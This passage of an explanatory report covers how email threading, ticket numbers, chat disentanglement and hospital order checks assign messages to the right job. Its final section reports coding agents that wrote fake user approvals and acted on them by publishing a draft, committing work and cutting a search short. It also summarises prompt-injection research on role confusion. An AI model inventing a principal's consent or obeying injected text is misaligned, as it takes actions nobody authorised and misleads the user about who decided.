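| 3. Practice to school | Invoice | none | B | A |
| 4. School to practice | Re: Invoice | none | C | A |

Before step 5, the school's reply is in a thread by itself. Afterwards, it shares a thread with the school's invoice, but also with both of the hotel's emails. The server also doesn't show that email 4 answers email 3, because its rules place emails 1, 3 and 4 side by side under a new placeholder.

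The server applies step 5 to every thread, so the hotel's and the school's exchanges would merge even if all four emails had perfect References lines. The rule doesn't compare the people involved or the dates, so an "Invoice" thread from three years ago would join them too, unless the mail program had limited its search to recent messages. RFC 5256 also defines a simpler method, nicknamed "poor man's threading", that groups messages by subject alone.

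A merged thread is a nuisance for a person reading mail. In *Re: Threading*, a message to a GNOME mailing list in 2000, a developer called it annoying to see two emails titled "hello" threaded together. The reader sees at once that the emails are unrelated. But an agent that loads the whole thread before writing to the school has the hotel's prices in its context, along with any approval in the hotel's emails.

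The subject line is still useful evidence. A match on a rare subject, such as "Harbour Hotel, revised invoice 2291", should carry more match weight than a match on a common one, such as "Invoice", as with surnames. The assistant could also refuse to join two emails by subject unless they share a correspondent outside the practice. That would keep the hotel's emails separate from the school's, but it wouldn't separate two jobs for the same client.

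### Ticket numbers

Support desk software often avoids relying on headers by giving each request, or ticket, a number and putting it in the subject line, as in "[#4821]", or in the reply address, as in "support+4821". The software files any email with that number under ticket 4821. This works even if the customer's mail program drops the headers or the customer changes the rest of the subject. It fails when a customer deletes the number or replies to an old email to report a new fault.

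A ticket number can be good evidence of which workstream a message belongs to, but it is poor evidence of who sent it. Honest customers rarely quote somebody else's number by accident, which is why the invoice number was such strong evidence in the record linkage example. But an outsider can quote one deliberately. If a desk numbers its tickets in order, anyone who receives ticket 4821 can be fairly sure that 4820 belongs to another customer. Security researchers have documented help desks that let people join a conversation by quoting a guessable number, sometimes together with a sender address that an outsider could forge. In the worst cases, the outsider could then read the earlier messages between the customer and the desk.

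A long random code is impractical to guess, since 128 random bits give about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible codes. But everyone who receives the email also receives the code, as does anyone they forward it to. Including the code in a reply is evidence that the writer has had access to the ticket's mail, but it doesn't show which of those people is writing or what they are allowed to decide.

### Conversations that share a channel

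Many workplace chat programs let people reply in a thread, which gives the agent a link much like the References header in email. In a channel where people don't use threads, the agent has only the time, sender and text of each message. Computer scientists call sorting such a stream into separate conversations disentanglement. The standard version puts every message in exactly one conversation, but an agent may need to attach a message to two tasks. Lund, for example, could approve the hotel's invoice and ask for the school's drawings in the same message.

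Elsner and Charniak (2008) divided the task into two stages. A classifier first estimates how likely it is that one message in a pair responds to the other, using features such as shared words, the time between them and whether one mentions the other's author by name. A clustering program then groups the linked messages into conversations. Like record linkage, this method breaks a large sorting problem into many pairwise comparisons.

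The main benchmark is a set of chat logs in which people help each other with Ubuntu, a free operating system. In *A Large-Scale Corpus for Conversation Disentanglement*, Kummerfeld, Gouravajhala and colleagues (2019) annotated 77,563 messages with the earlier messages they reply to, 16 times as many as all previously released collections combined. They were the first to settle disagreements between annotators. Using their annotations to check a widely used collection of dialogues, they found that 80% of its conversations were missing messages or contained messages that didn't belong.

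People find the task hard too. Takada and Mori (2026) note in *DD-GEPA* that the annotators of the Ubuntu logs reached a kappa below 0.75, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Takada and Mori attribute the disagreement to the number of earlier messages an annotator must choose from and the variety of topics and participants.

Speech gives even fewer clues about which thread a remark belongs to. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Identify Conversation Threads for Collaborative Learning Analysis* (Ravi, David and colleagues, 2025) cites work from 1996 in which trained researchers who divided the same conversation into threads agreed on between 15% and 87% of it. Ravi and colleagues wrote a guidebook with rules and examples to make such judgements more consistent. Part of their material comes from six high school students who worked in small groups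 during a five-day online data science workshop. Unlike the Ubuntu annotation, their scheme allows a single turn to contribute to several threads.

### What one wrong link can do

Researchers score disentanglement in several ways, and a system can do well on one measure while failing on another. Three measures matter most here.

Link F1 measures how accurately a system identifies individual reply links. Precision is the share of the system's links that are right, recall is the share of the true links that the system finds, and F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A message that starts a conversation counts as linked to itself.

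Exact-conversation F1 applies the same formula to whole conversations. The system gets credit for a conversation only if it finds every message in it and adds no others.

Variation of information compares the system's grouping of messages into conversations with the annotators' grouping. It is the sum H(true | system) + H(system | true), measured in bits. The first term is how unsure you would still be about a message's true conversation if you knew where the system had put it, and it increases when the system merges conversations. The second is how unsure you would be about the system's choice if you knew the true conversation, and it increases when the system splits conversations. The benchmark divides the sum by its largest possible value, log₂ n for n messages, and reverses the scale so that 100 is perfect.

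Six messages are enough to show how these can diverge. Lund asks in the office channel whether the hotel's invoice has gone out (message 1), and the bookkeeper answers that it is waiting for her approval (2). An architect asks where the school's drawings are (3), and the bookkeeper points to the shared folder (4). Lund then writes that the hotel's new figure is right (5) and adds, "Go ahead and send it" (6). There are two conversations, one with messages 1, 2, 5 and 6 and the other with messages 3 and 4. Each row below shows what happens if a system makes just one mistake:

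| Mistake | Link F1 | Conversations recovered whole | Exact-conversation F1 | Variation of information, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Links message 6 to message 2 instead of 5 | 83% | 2 of 2 | 100% | 100 |
| Treats message 5 as the start of a conversation | 83% | 1 of 2 | 40% | 74 |
| Links message 3 to message 2 | 83% | 0 of 2 | 0% | 64 |

Each of the three systems gets five of the six links right. The first system's error does no harm, because messages 2 and 5 belong to the same conversation. The second system separates Lund's approval from the invoice, which is a missed match. The third puts the architect's question in the hotel conversation, along with its correctly linked answer. The merged conversation covers both an invoice and some drawings, so "send it" could refer to either.

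Small error rates also add up over a long conversation, and a building job can easily run to hundreds of messages. Suppose a system places each message correctly 95% of the time and its mistakes are independent. It will keep a ten-message conversation together about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰) and a 40-message conversation about 13% of the time, before counting any messages wrongly added from other conversations.

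For an agent, the exact-conversation score is too strict in one respect, because the assistant can send the right invoice even if it has misfiled a thank-you note from last month. Link F1 is misleading because it penalises a wrong parent within the right conversation as heavily as a link that merges two clients' affairs. Neither score measures what the agent does with the message.

### How language models do

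As recently as May 2025, *Multi-Party Conversational Agents* (Sapkota, Shah and colleagues), a survey of research on agents in group conversations, reported that GPT-4 had done worse at disentanglement than a specialised model that used a graph of who spoke to whom and which messages replied to which. General language models seemed to be poor at the task.

Much of the trouble came from how researchers had posed the question. In *Rethinking Dialogue Disentanglement for LLMs via Dialogue-Level Assignment and Subsequent Context*, Takada and Mori (2026) first reran the earlier prompt, in which a model had to pick the message that a new message answered. On 500 messages, GPT-4.1 recovered no conversation exactly. They then showed the model the conversations it had identified so far, each with its participants and the time since its last message, and asked which of them, if any, the new message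 belonged to. They also showed it the messages that came next. Exact-conversation F1 rose from 0 to 31 for GPT-4.1 and from 31 to 55 for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (2025).

The researchers then ran the new method on the benchmark's 5,000 test messages. The table sets their results beside those of older methods and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol, which they tested in October 2026 for the revised version of *DD-GEPA*:

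| System | Variation of information, out of 100 | Exact-conversation F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Elsner and Charniak's method | 82.1 | 15.5 |
| Kummerfeld and colleagues' neural networks | 91.5 | 38.0 |
| Best specialised model, 2023 | 96.2 | 51.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 95.4 | 47.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.2 | 61.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 97.1 | 61.8 |

The language models in the table had no training on this task, and two of the three beat every specialised system. Even the best recovered only about three in five conversations exactly, despite scoring 97 on variation of information, the same gap as in the six-message example. GPT-5.6-Sol scored almost the same as the much older Gemini 2.5 Pro, but it ran with reasoning switched off and a different prompt. Part of the remaining error may come from messages the annotators could not easily agree on. The logs have been public for years, so the models may have seen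 them in training.

An early mistake in this procedure can make a later one look reasonable, which would matter in a running agent. The model handles one message at a time, looks back over the previous 70, and never revises a decision. If it puts a message in the wrong conversation, that placement is part of its input when it places the next one.

Takada and Mori examined the errors of Qwen3-32B, the best of the four open models in that study, and found that many involved short messages such as "it is", "hi" or "WTF!". Placing these correctly depended on which conversation the speaker was already in, but the model often attached them to the message just before. The prompt, which included a note that replies tend to be close together, may have encouraged this. The other frequent error was to treat an unfamiliar technical term as a new topic. When people wrote "hoary", the code name of an old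 Ubuntu version, the model linked it to Ubuntu but not to the conversation in progress.

Both errors would be serious in Lund's office. Approvals are often as short as "yes" or "fine, go ahead" and can arrive well after the question. Architects also use a lot of jargon. An assistant that knows who is waiting for an answer from whom should handle these messages better than one that mainly compares words and positions.

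Speed may also be a problem on local hardware. In the same study, an open model took about 24 hours to process 2,500 messages on a high-end graphics card, or roughly 35 seconds each. That rate could work for an office channel but would be too slow for a busy support channel.

### Tuning the prompt

Chats often contain personal information, so an office may prefer a model it can run on its own computer. Small models do much worse with a prompt written by hand. Takada and Mori's *DD-GEPA* used software to improve the prompt for Qwen3.5-9B, a model small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card. The paper's revised version calls the method APO-DD.

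The software gives the small model three training examples at a time. A larger model reads the resulting mistakes and proposes a change to the instructions or to how the prompt lays out the chat. If the change improves the results on those examples, the software tests it on a larger validation set and adds it to a pool of candidates. After 100,000 model calls, the software picks the candidate with the best validation score.

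This raised the average of seven scores on the Ubuntu test from 57.5 to 68.7, and exact-conversation F1 from 32.7 to 43.2. The best prompt changed the layout by listing the participants in each conversation and marking the later messages as ones that the model could not choose. Longer instructions with detailed rules helped less. The software also added a short instruction to the new layout, telling the model to consider meaning as well as matching speakers, so the layout may not account for the whole improvement. The same prompt was also the best for this model on Slack chats about software, which are closer to office conversation, with an average of 66.9 and an exact-conversation F1 of 39.8.

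The improvements did not carry over reliably to another model. One layout tuned for Qwen3.5-9B lowered the average score of Gemma-4-12B, a small Google model, from 69.1 with the handwritten prompt to 48.9. But in another setting, instructions tuned for Qwen raised Gemma's score from 70.3 to 76.1. An operator who switches models would therefore have to retest the sorting, even with the same prompt.

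Better threading can also help a model with later tasks. Ravi and colleagues asked language models to classify what speakers were doing, such as agreeing, building on an idea or encouraging someone to say more. The models did better when the transcript had clear thread labels. An assistant makes a similar judgement when it decides whether "go ahead" is an approval.

### Deciding before the next message arrives

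Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 could see up to 50 messages sent after the one they were sorting. This is reasonable for organising an archive, but an agent that acts as soon as a message arrives has no later messages to consult. The researchers did not test either model on the 5,000 messages without the later messages, so their exact-conversation scores should not be taken as estimates of live performance.

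Their October 2026 tests separate the two situations. They asked each model either for the message that the new one was answering or for the conversation it belonged to, with and without up to 15 later messages. These are the average scores with the handwritten prompts:

| Model | Answered message: earlier messages only | Answered message: later messages too | Conversation: earlier messages only | Conversation: later messages too |
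|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 57.5 | 49.0 | 56.1 | 56.1 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 69.1 | 70.3 | 65.9 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 72.7 | 72.6 | 66.8 | 70.1 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67.9 | 74.4 | 73.2 | 75.2 |

Seeing later messages raised Qwen3.8-27B's score by up to 6.5 points and lowered the smallest model's by 8.5. It made almost no difference to GPT-5.6-Sol when the model had to name the message being answered, with variation of information at 97.0 without later messages and 97.1 with them. The tuned Qwen3.5-9B's best average was 67.2 without them and 68.7 with them. These results suggest that an agent that has to decide before later messages arrive is not at a great disadvantage on the average message.

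Later messages can hurt partly because some models confuse them with the options. In the January study, on a separate set of 2,500 messages, Gemma 3 27B's exact-conversation F1 fell from 36.9 with no later messages to 15.3 with 20. Takada and Mori suspect that the model mistook later messages for possible parents. That is easy to prevent in an agent, where code can reject any answer not on the list of open workstreams.

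An average over thousands of chat messages is a poor guide to the few that matter most. If Lund writes "send it" and a minute later adds "the hotel one, I mean", an assistant that waited two minutes before acting on the first message would send the right invoice. The value of waiting varies, though. Fifteen more messages may take a minute to arrive in a busy help channel and two days in a small office, and they may all be unrelated to the request.

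Email threads can also change after an assistant has acted on them. A mail server can rerun the threading algorithm whenever a message arrives, and a late email may fill a placeholder or merge two threads through a shared subject. The assistant can then correct its files, but it cannot take back an invoice it has sent. Its log should keep the thread as it stood when the assistant acted, because the mailbox may later show a different one.

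## Hospital orders placed for the wrong patient

A hospital doctor who orders a drug for the wrong patient can often cancel the order before anyone acts on it. Since 2010, researchers have used these cancellations to count wrong-patient orders, a human version of the mistake the architects' assistant might make.

In nearly all US hospitals, clinicians order drugs, scans and blood tests through an electronic patient record. In a wrong-patient order, the drug and dose suit the patient the clinician has in mind, and the clinician has the authority to order them, but the open record belongs to another patient. This can harm both patients, since one may receive a drug they don't need while the other goes without it.

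*Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification* (Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues, 2026) describes a newborn whose record carried his mother's name. A clinician mistook him for her and ordered psychiatric drugs for him. In another case, staff let a patient in cardiac arrest die because they had opened someone else's record, which contained a do-not-resuscitate order. *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record* (Salmasian, Blanchfield and colleagues, 2020) notes that clinicians place more than 99.9% of orders for the right patient, but that the rest still amount to about 600,000 a year in the United States.

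### Counting the orders that clinicians take back

Hospitals used to rely on staff to report orders placed for the wrong patient. The *Measure Worksheet* from the National Quality Forum, a US body that endorses healthcare quality measures, cites a 2003 analysis of such reports. That analysis found an average of nine wrong-patient orders per hospital over seven months. By contrast, Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders* that clinicians at four New York hospitals placed 5,246 such orders in 2009.

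Their method, called retract-and-reorder, needs no reports. A database query searches the record system's log for three actions in sequence:

1. A clinician places an order for one patient.
2. The same clinician cancels it within 10 minutes, before anyone has acted on it.
3. Within the next 10 minutes, the same clinician places the same order for a different patient.

The two orders can differ in detail, because the computer may adjust a dose to the patient's weight. If a doctor dictates an order to a nurse, the nurse counts as the clinician, because the nurse is the one who may select the wrong record. The rate is the number of these sequences divided by the number of orders, usually stated per 100,000 orders.

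A cancellation alone is poor evidence of a wrong-patient order. Spector, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *A framework for developing, validating, and utilizing automated measures of order errors*, report that clinicians in their health system cancelled 385,965 orders within half an hour of placing them in 2018, or 1.8% of all orders. The clinician then placed the order for another patient in only about 3% of these cases, and reordered for the same patient with a change, such as a different dose, in 29%.

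To check how often the full sequence marks a real mistake, researchers at three health systems phoned clinicians within hours of the event. The share of flagged events that turn out to be real is the measure's positive predictive value:

| Health system | Year | Time limits | Confirmed as wrong-patient orders | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montefiore | 2010 | 10 minutes each | 170 of 223 | 76% |
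| VA New York Harbor | 2015 | 10 minutes each | 81 of 100 | 81% |
| NewYork-Presbyterian | 2019 | 10 minutes each | 188 of 245 | 77% |
| NewYork-Presbyterian | 2019 | 11 to 30 minutes | 24 of 84 | 29% |

The last row shows why the developers kept the limits short. Some false alarms remain even within 10 minutes, such as when a clinician cancels a duplicate order and then happens to order the same test for the next patient. The interviews also depend on busy people admitting a mistake, so Spector and colleagues recommend open questions about what happened. In their method, two clinicians then classify each event separately and count uncertain cases as false alarms.

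The National Quality Forum lists 6,885 flagged events among Montefiore's 9,024,723 orders. The estimate of 5,246 wrong-patient orders is 76.2% of the flagged events, so it seems to include a correction for false alarms. It equals 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000. According to Columbia University's *Our Impact*, one in six clinicians placed at least one that year, and one in 37 inpatients had another patient's order placed in their record.

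The phone calls also showed why the mistakes happened. Spector and colleagues report that interruptions explained 80.6% of the confirmed errors. A doctor would switch to a second patient's record to deal with an interruption, then resume ordering for the first patient without switching back. Clicking on a neighbouring name in a list, which focus groups and surveys had suggested was common, explained only 10.6%. A physician quoted in *Patient safety incidents associated with EMR use*, a survey of Swiss doctors, had made a similar mistake, clicking on a new patient's name and realising only later that the previous patient's record was still open.

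### What the count leaves out

At Montefiore, clinicians cancelled their wrong-patient orders after an average of 78 seconds. The method counts only mistakes that the same person notices and corrects quickly, so it misses orders that a pharmacist stops, that a colleague re-enters for the right patient, or that nobody notices. The unnoticed orders are the most likely to harm someone. Of the events the query flagged, 76% were real errors, but this figure doesn't measure what share of all wrong-patient orders the query finds.

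One reviewer for the National Quality Forum thought the link between these corrected errors and patient harm was unclear. The measure's developers argue that near misses and harmful errors have the same causes, so preventing one should prevent the other. They cite a 1995 study of 4,031 patient records in which 247 harmful drug events and 194 near misses had similar causes. Near misses are also up to 100 times as common as harmful errors, which makes a trial of reasonable size possible.

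Even if the errors have similar causes, clinicians may not notice the same share of them after a hospital changes its software. Suppose clinicians place 100 wrong-patient orders a month and correct 60. If a new check prevents 20 of the 100 errors and clinicians still notice 60% of the rest, the number of corrected orders falls to 48. It would also fall to 48 if the software prevented nothing and clinicians noticed fewer of their mistakes. A feature that helped them notice more mistakes just after ordering would raise the number while making patients safer.

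Trials of ways to prevent wrong-patient orders mostly rely on this count, and Adelman, who helped develop it, led several of them. The wider literature is small. *Automated search methods for identifying wrong patient order entry* (Garrod, Fox and Rutter, 2023) includes only 15 papers from a search of studies published up to 2021.

### Clicking a button or retyping the details

Between December 2010 and June 2011, Adelman and colleagues randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three groups. The first saw an alert with the patient's name, gender and age, and had to click once to continue. The second had to type the patient's initials, gender and age before the order screen would open. The third had no extra check.

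The trial covered 901,776 ordering sessions, each a series of orders by one clinician for one patient. The click reduced the odds of a retract-and-reorder event by 16% (95% confidence interval 2% to 28%), and retyping reduced them by 40% (29% to 50%). The intervals do not overlap, so retyping very probably prevented more errors than clicking.

A likely explanation is that a clinician can click the button without comparing the name on the screen with the patient she has in mind. If she has to type the patient's details and is thinking of the patient she intends to treat, the details she types won't match the wrong record. However, retyping also added 6.6 seconds per session, and the pause alone may have helped.

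Two later studies tested similar checks in emergency departments. *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System* (Green, Hripcsak and colleagues, 2015) tested a confirmation box that clinicians could not close for 2.5 seconds. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* (Lombardi, Gaston-Kim and colleagues, 2016) tested having clinicians type the patient's initials and year of birth.

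| Check | Study | Change in near misses | Time per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| One click | Adelman and colleagues, randomised trial | 16% lower odds | not listed |
| Retyping initials, gender and age | Adelman and colleagues, randomised trial | 40% lower odds | 6.6 seconds |
| Confirming after a forced wait | Green and colleagues, five departments, before and after | 30% fewer at first, 24.8% fewer after two years | 4.2 seconds |
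| Retyping initials and year of birth | Lombardi and colleagues, eight-week pilot, before and after | 35% fewer | 6.2 seconds, or 4.0 for experienced users |

Green and colleagues' result suggests that a forced pause can prevent errors without any retyping. But a before-and-after comparison is weaker evidence than a randomised trial, and emergency departments are busier than most wards. The difference between 30% and 16% therefore does not show that the pause made their check more effective than a single click.

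The confirmation box takes a few seconds each time, which NEJM Journal Watch, a publication that summarises medical research, says adds up to 1.5 hours of physician time per averted error, or 2.1 minutes per shift. That calculation counts only errors that clinicians would have caught themselves within minutes. The real benefit is that the box also prevented an unknown number of errors that would have gone unnoticed.

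### One open record or four

In 2016, the US government's safety guide for electronic records recommended limiting clinicians to one open record at a time, which might keep them from ending up in the wrong record after an interruption. The recommendation was based mainly on expert opinion. Adelman, Applebaum and colleagues (2019), in *Effect of Restriction of the Number of Concurrently Open Records*, tested the limit at a large New York health system. They randomly assigned 1,669 clinicians to one open record at a time and 1,687 to a maximum of four. Over 18 months, the clinicians placed 12.1 million orders in about 4.5 million sessions.

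The limit made no significant difference overall or in any setting:

| Setting | Wrong-patient sessions per 100,000, one record | Wrong-patient sessions per 100,000, up to four | Four-record group's sessions completed with only one open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency | 157.8 | 161.3 | 34.5% |
| Inpatient | 185.6 | 185.1 | 53.7% |
| Outpatient | 7.9 | 8.2 | 83.4% |
| All | 90.7 | 88.0 | 66.2% |

The last column shows that clinicians who could open four records usually had only one open when they completed their orders. The two groups therefore often worked in the same way, which would have made any harm from extra records harder to detect. Emergency departments provide the best test, because about two thirds of the sessions there involved several open records. The two groups' error rates there were still nearly identical, although the confidence interval allows for the limit reducing the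 odds of an error by up to 17%.

In the unrestricted group, errors increased with the number of open records, but this association largely disappeared once the researchers accounted for the setting, as Adelman explained in Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Do Electronic Health Records Cause Patient Mixups?* Doctors in emergency departments and hospital wards opened more records and made more mistakes than those in outpatient clinics. Adelman suspects that several open records are a sign of a busy workplace, where interruptions cause the errors. The limit does not stop those interruptions. A doctor with only one record open can still answer a question about a second patient and then place the first patient's order in the second patient's record.

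Weatherford and colleagues report that clinicians got around the limit by using coworkers' logins or giving orders verbally, and the guide's 2024 revision dropped the recommendation. Limiting the architects' assistant to one open job file would not help it decide which file to open.

The trial's error rates also imply that a check would take far more time per near miss prevented in outpatient clinics than on inpatient wards. Suppose retyping takes 6.6 seconds and prevents 40% of near misses in every setting, although the 2013 trial tested it only on orders for inpatients. Over 100,000 sessions, retyping would take about 183 hours. It would prevent about 74 near misses on inpatient wards, or one for every 2.5 hours of retyping, but only about three in outpatient clinics, or one for every 57 hours.

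### Names and photographs

Making patients easier to tell apart can prevent mistakes without extra work for clinicians. Hospitals often gave newborns temporary names, so Babygirl Jackson, Babygirl Johnson and Babygirl Jones could all be in the same unit. In a 50-bed intensive care unit, Adelman's team added the mother's first name, so Babygirl Jackson became Wendysgirl Jackson. Columbia University reports that the odds of a near miss fell by 36%. The Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, has required distinct names for newborns since 2019.

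In another study, summarised by the National Quality Forum, retyping reduced near misses in newborn intensive care from 117.2 to 60.2 per 100,000 orders. After the hospital added distinct names, the rate fell to 45.6. Twins remained a problem because names such as 1Wendysgirl and 2Wendysgirl differ by only one digit. Among 10,819 newborns, the rate was 66.0 for twins and other multiples and 41.7 for single babies, and mix-ups between siblings seemed to explain the difference. Two jobs for the same hotel would likewise need clearly different names.

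Salmasian and colleagues studied about 2.6 million orders and found significantly fewer wrong-patient orders when the record displayed the patient's photograph at the top of the screen. In *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024) found 40% lower odds of a retract-and-reorder event in a children's hospital system when the record included a photograph. Neither study assigned photographs at random, so other differences between patients with and without them might explain part of the reduction.

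*Displaying Patient Photos in Medical Records Reduces Errors, Improves Patient Safety*, from the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality, describes a randomised trial that has since addressed this problem. The trial compared clinicians who saw no patient photographs with those who saw them in a banner, in a pop-up alert that required a click, or in both. All three displays reduced wrong-patient orders, and the banner worked about as well as the pop-up. The registry entry that Syfrah (2018) reproduces lists 10,426 participants and results posted in March 2025. The 2024 guide now strongly recommends photographs.

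### Alert fatigue

People who see the same alert many times a day may start dismissing it without reading it, which is called alert fatigue. In the photograph trial, adding a pop-up to the banner brought a small improvement that was not statistically significant. Adelman judged the pop-up "likely not worth the burden to alert fatigue."

Direct evidence that identity checks lose their effect over time is limited. In Green and colleagues' study, the reduction in errors shrank from 30% to 24.8% over two years. Clinicians may have started to ignore the check, but other changes in the emergency departments could also explain the difference. Most of the benefit lasted despite the repetition. Still, a banner that doesn't interrupt clinicians is a better choice if it prevents as many errors.

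### Where the comparison with agents fails

A doctor who returns to the wrong record usually still knows which patient she meant to treat. Spector and colleagues would call this an execution error, because she planned the right action but carried it out wrongly. In a planning error, the intended action itself is wrong. An agent can make both kinds. Lund's assistant makes an execution error if it means to send the hotel's invoice but attaches the school's. It makes a planning error if it wrongly concludes that her approval was for the school and sends the school's invoice, and everything it did will then look consistent with its plan.

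Retyping would not catch that planning error, because the assistant would confidently type "school" or might copy the name from the file it has open. Hospital staff sometimes defeat a check in a similar way. Weatherford and colleagues report that staff can scan a copy of a patient's barcode away from the bedside, which satisfies the software without confirming who is in the bed. For an agent, a useful check would compare the invoice with separate evidence, such as the thread in which Lund gave her approval.

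The retract-and-reorder count is unreliable here for the same reason. An agent that never notices its mistakes leaves no corrections in its log, so its error rate would appear to be zero, which is lower than the rate for an agent that finds and fixes its mistakes. Some actions also leave no time for a correction. A doctor can cancel an order after 78 seconds, but by then an emailed invoice has usually reached the client. The practice could hold outgoing invoices for 10 minutes, but this would help only if somebody checked them during that time.

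Lund's own corrections would be more informative. Spector and colleagues suggest extending their method to cases where one clinician cancels and replaces another's order, as a supervising doctor might do for an intern. The practice could count the times Lund cancels the school's invoice and sends the hotel's instead. That count would still miss the mistakes she never sees, so measuring an agent's error rate also requires test cases with known answers.

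The trials of identity checks apply more directly to Lund than to her assistant. If the assistant keeps asking her, "Send the hotel's invoice?", she may start clicking yes without reading the name. Asking "Which client's invoice did you approve?" would make her name the client, much as retyping made doctors name the patient. That question would also take her longer to answer. The hospital studies did not test whether it would reduce an agent's mistakes.

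## Coding agents that took automatic notices for the user's approval

In the first half of 2026, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported that it had acted on approvals nobody had given. Claude Code lets Claude models edit files and run commands on a developer's computer. It can start long jobs in the background and continue when it receives a notice that one has finished. In at least two of the reports, the false approval came right after such a notice.

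### What users saw

Dwyer (2026), in *The worst bug I've seen so far in Claude Code*, describes two cases from late January. In the first, he asked the agent to preview an article and list its five worst typos. It found five, then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy," and published the draft. When Dwyer asked what had happened, it replied, "Ha, no that was your message!" In the second, the agent asked whether it should rerun an incomplete search for cheap flights, then answered for Dwyer, "That's enough, thanks!" and added that he would check the missing routes himself.

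By April, Dwyer had found similar reports from other people. One Reddit user's agent wrote "Tear down the H100 too", an order to shut down an expensive graphics processor, and attributed the order to the user. Another agent, used by a developer called nathell, asked, "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own answer as permission to save the work to the project's history. By nathell's account, several background commands had finished between the question and the answer.

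Edward James Young and a colleague saw the fault while Claude Code was checking on training runs in a loop. According to *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages*, the agent would produce a message beginning with "Human:" between checks and then act on it. Some of these messages told it to monitor the runs differently, and it did. The pair saw this with both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

A commenter on Young's post described a case much like nathell's. The agent had offered to commit some work and update a file of standing instructions. A notice reported that a background experiment had finished, and the text after it began, "Yes, please commit," then approved the update and specified a new default setting for future experiments. The commenter interrupted to say they hadn't typed that. The agent agreed that the message wasn't theirs and said it had changed nothing.

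The known harm was small. Dwyer's typos were public until the agent corrected them, and he had to ask again for the flights. These cases are anecdotes, so we can't tell from them how often the fault occurs. Dwyer suspected that people notice it only when the agent gives itself permission to do something bad. An invented "yes" that matched what the user wanted would probably go unnoticed.

### Where the false approvals came from

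In his April article, Dwyer blamed the harness, which he thought was labelling the model's internal reasoning as the user's words. That would explain why the model was so sure he had written them. After a long discussion on Hacker News, he added an update that cast doubt on this explanation. People had seen similar behaviour in other interfaces and with other models, including on ChatGPT's website. The behaviour also seemed more common when a conversation had nearly filled the context window, the amount of text a model can take in at once.

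There is good evidence that the harness mixed up some sources. Anthropic later confirmed that Claude Code had been treating scheduled tasks and webhooks as keyboard input. A developer building software around Claude Code also reported that its transcripts stored messages from subagents, the helper agents it starts, under the type "user", although other fields in the same record showed where the messages came from. HexDocs' *ClaudeCode.Message.SystemMessage.TaskNotification*, the documentation for a third-party library, lists background notices as system messages with a task ID and a status such as "completed" or "failed". The harness therefore had the information it needed to distinguish a notice from a user's message.

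But a mislabelled notice cannot explain the words, because no notice about a finished job would call Dwyer's typos intentional. Dwyer's own theory that the words were mislabelled reasoning also fits poorly. "Please deploy" is how a user talks to an agent, and reasoning usually reads more like notes.

The model probably wrote these messages itself. Language models learn to continue text, and that can include the user's side of a conversation. Chat software normally prevents this by ending the model's turn when it produces the marker that opens a user's turn, but a model that writes "Human:" in ordinary letters may not trigger that stop. Some commenters on Young's post suspected that the markers had broken. Others worried about something like motivated reasoning, since a model that invents permission to skip a test no longer has to choose between obeying the user and cutting corners. It isn't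 clear from the reports which explanation is right. The flight search did end early, which fits motivated reasoning, but "Yes, please commit" only accepted what the agent had already offered to do.

The clearest confirmation comes from another coding tool, Cursor. In *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* (2026), a user reported that Opus 4.7 had offered several options and then acted on a message saying "I choose B" in Chinese, which the user had never sent. Cursor's staff identified two faults. Their software sometimes sent the model a message falsely stating that its last reply had been interrupted, so the model carried on. The model also repeated the labels that Cursor uses to mark user messages, and the software failed to treat them as plain text. Together the faults created a loop that used up part of the user's paid quota. The user received about $30 and stopped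 using Cursor. Staff later said that newer versions produced far fewer false interruptions, but that they were still tracking the invented user messages.

So the harness and the model can both contribute to one false approval. The agent asks a question, but a notice arrives instead of the user's answer and prompts the model to write something. The most likely text at that point is an answer, so the model writes one and then reads it as the user's. This sequence fits nathell's case and the commenter's, but it fits the typo case less well because Dwyer mentions neither a notice nor a question.

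Notices can also interfere with a real approval. timvisher-dd (2026) traced one such bug in software that connects Claude Code to other programs. When a background command finished, the model wrote a short extra response, but the software had already stopped listening, so the response stayed in a queue. When the user later typed "yes" to approve something, the software delivered the queued response as though it were the reply.

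### Why a model accepts its own words as the user's

When a model invents an approval, the role label on its turn marks the words as its own, but *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) suggests that this label is a weak signal. The researchers put identical passages of web text under different role labels and trained a simple classifier to tell from a model's internal state which label a passage had. Because the wording never varied, the classifier could learn only the effect of the label.

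They next relabelled real user messages as tool output. If the models relied on labels, the classifier should have identified these messages as tool output. Instead, across four open models, it gave them an average probability of 76% to 88% of being user text, and never more than 20% of being tool output. The classifier's results also predicted whether an agent would follow a command it should have ignored. In 1,000 trials with such a command on a web page, the agent followed the command 2% of the time when the classifier gave it the lowest probability of being user text, and 70% of the time when that probability was highest.

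This helps explain how the model could mistake "Please deploy" for Dwyer's instruction even though the text was in the model's own turn. It also counts against his first theory, because mislabelled reasoning would probably still have looked like reasoning. When Ye and colleagues put one model's reasoning under a user label in a test conversation, the text still registered as 85% reasoning and only 2% user text.

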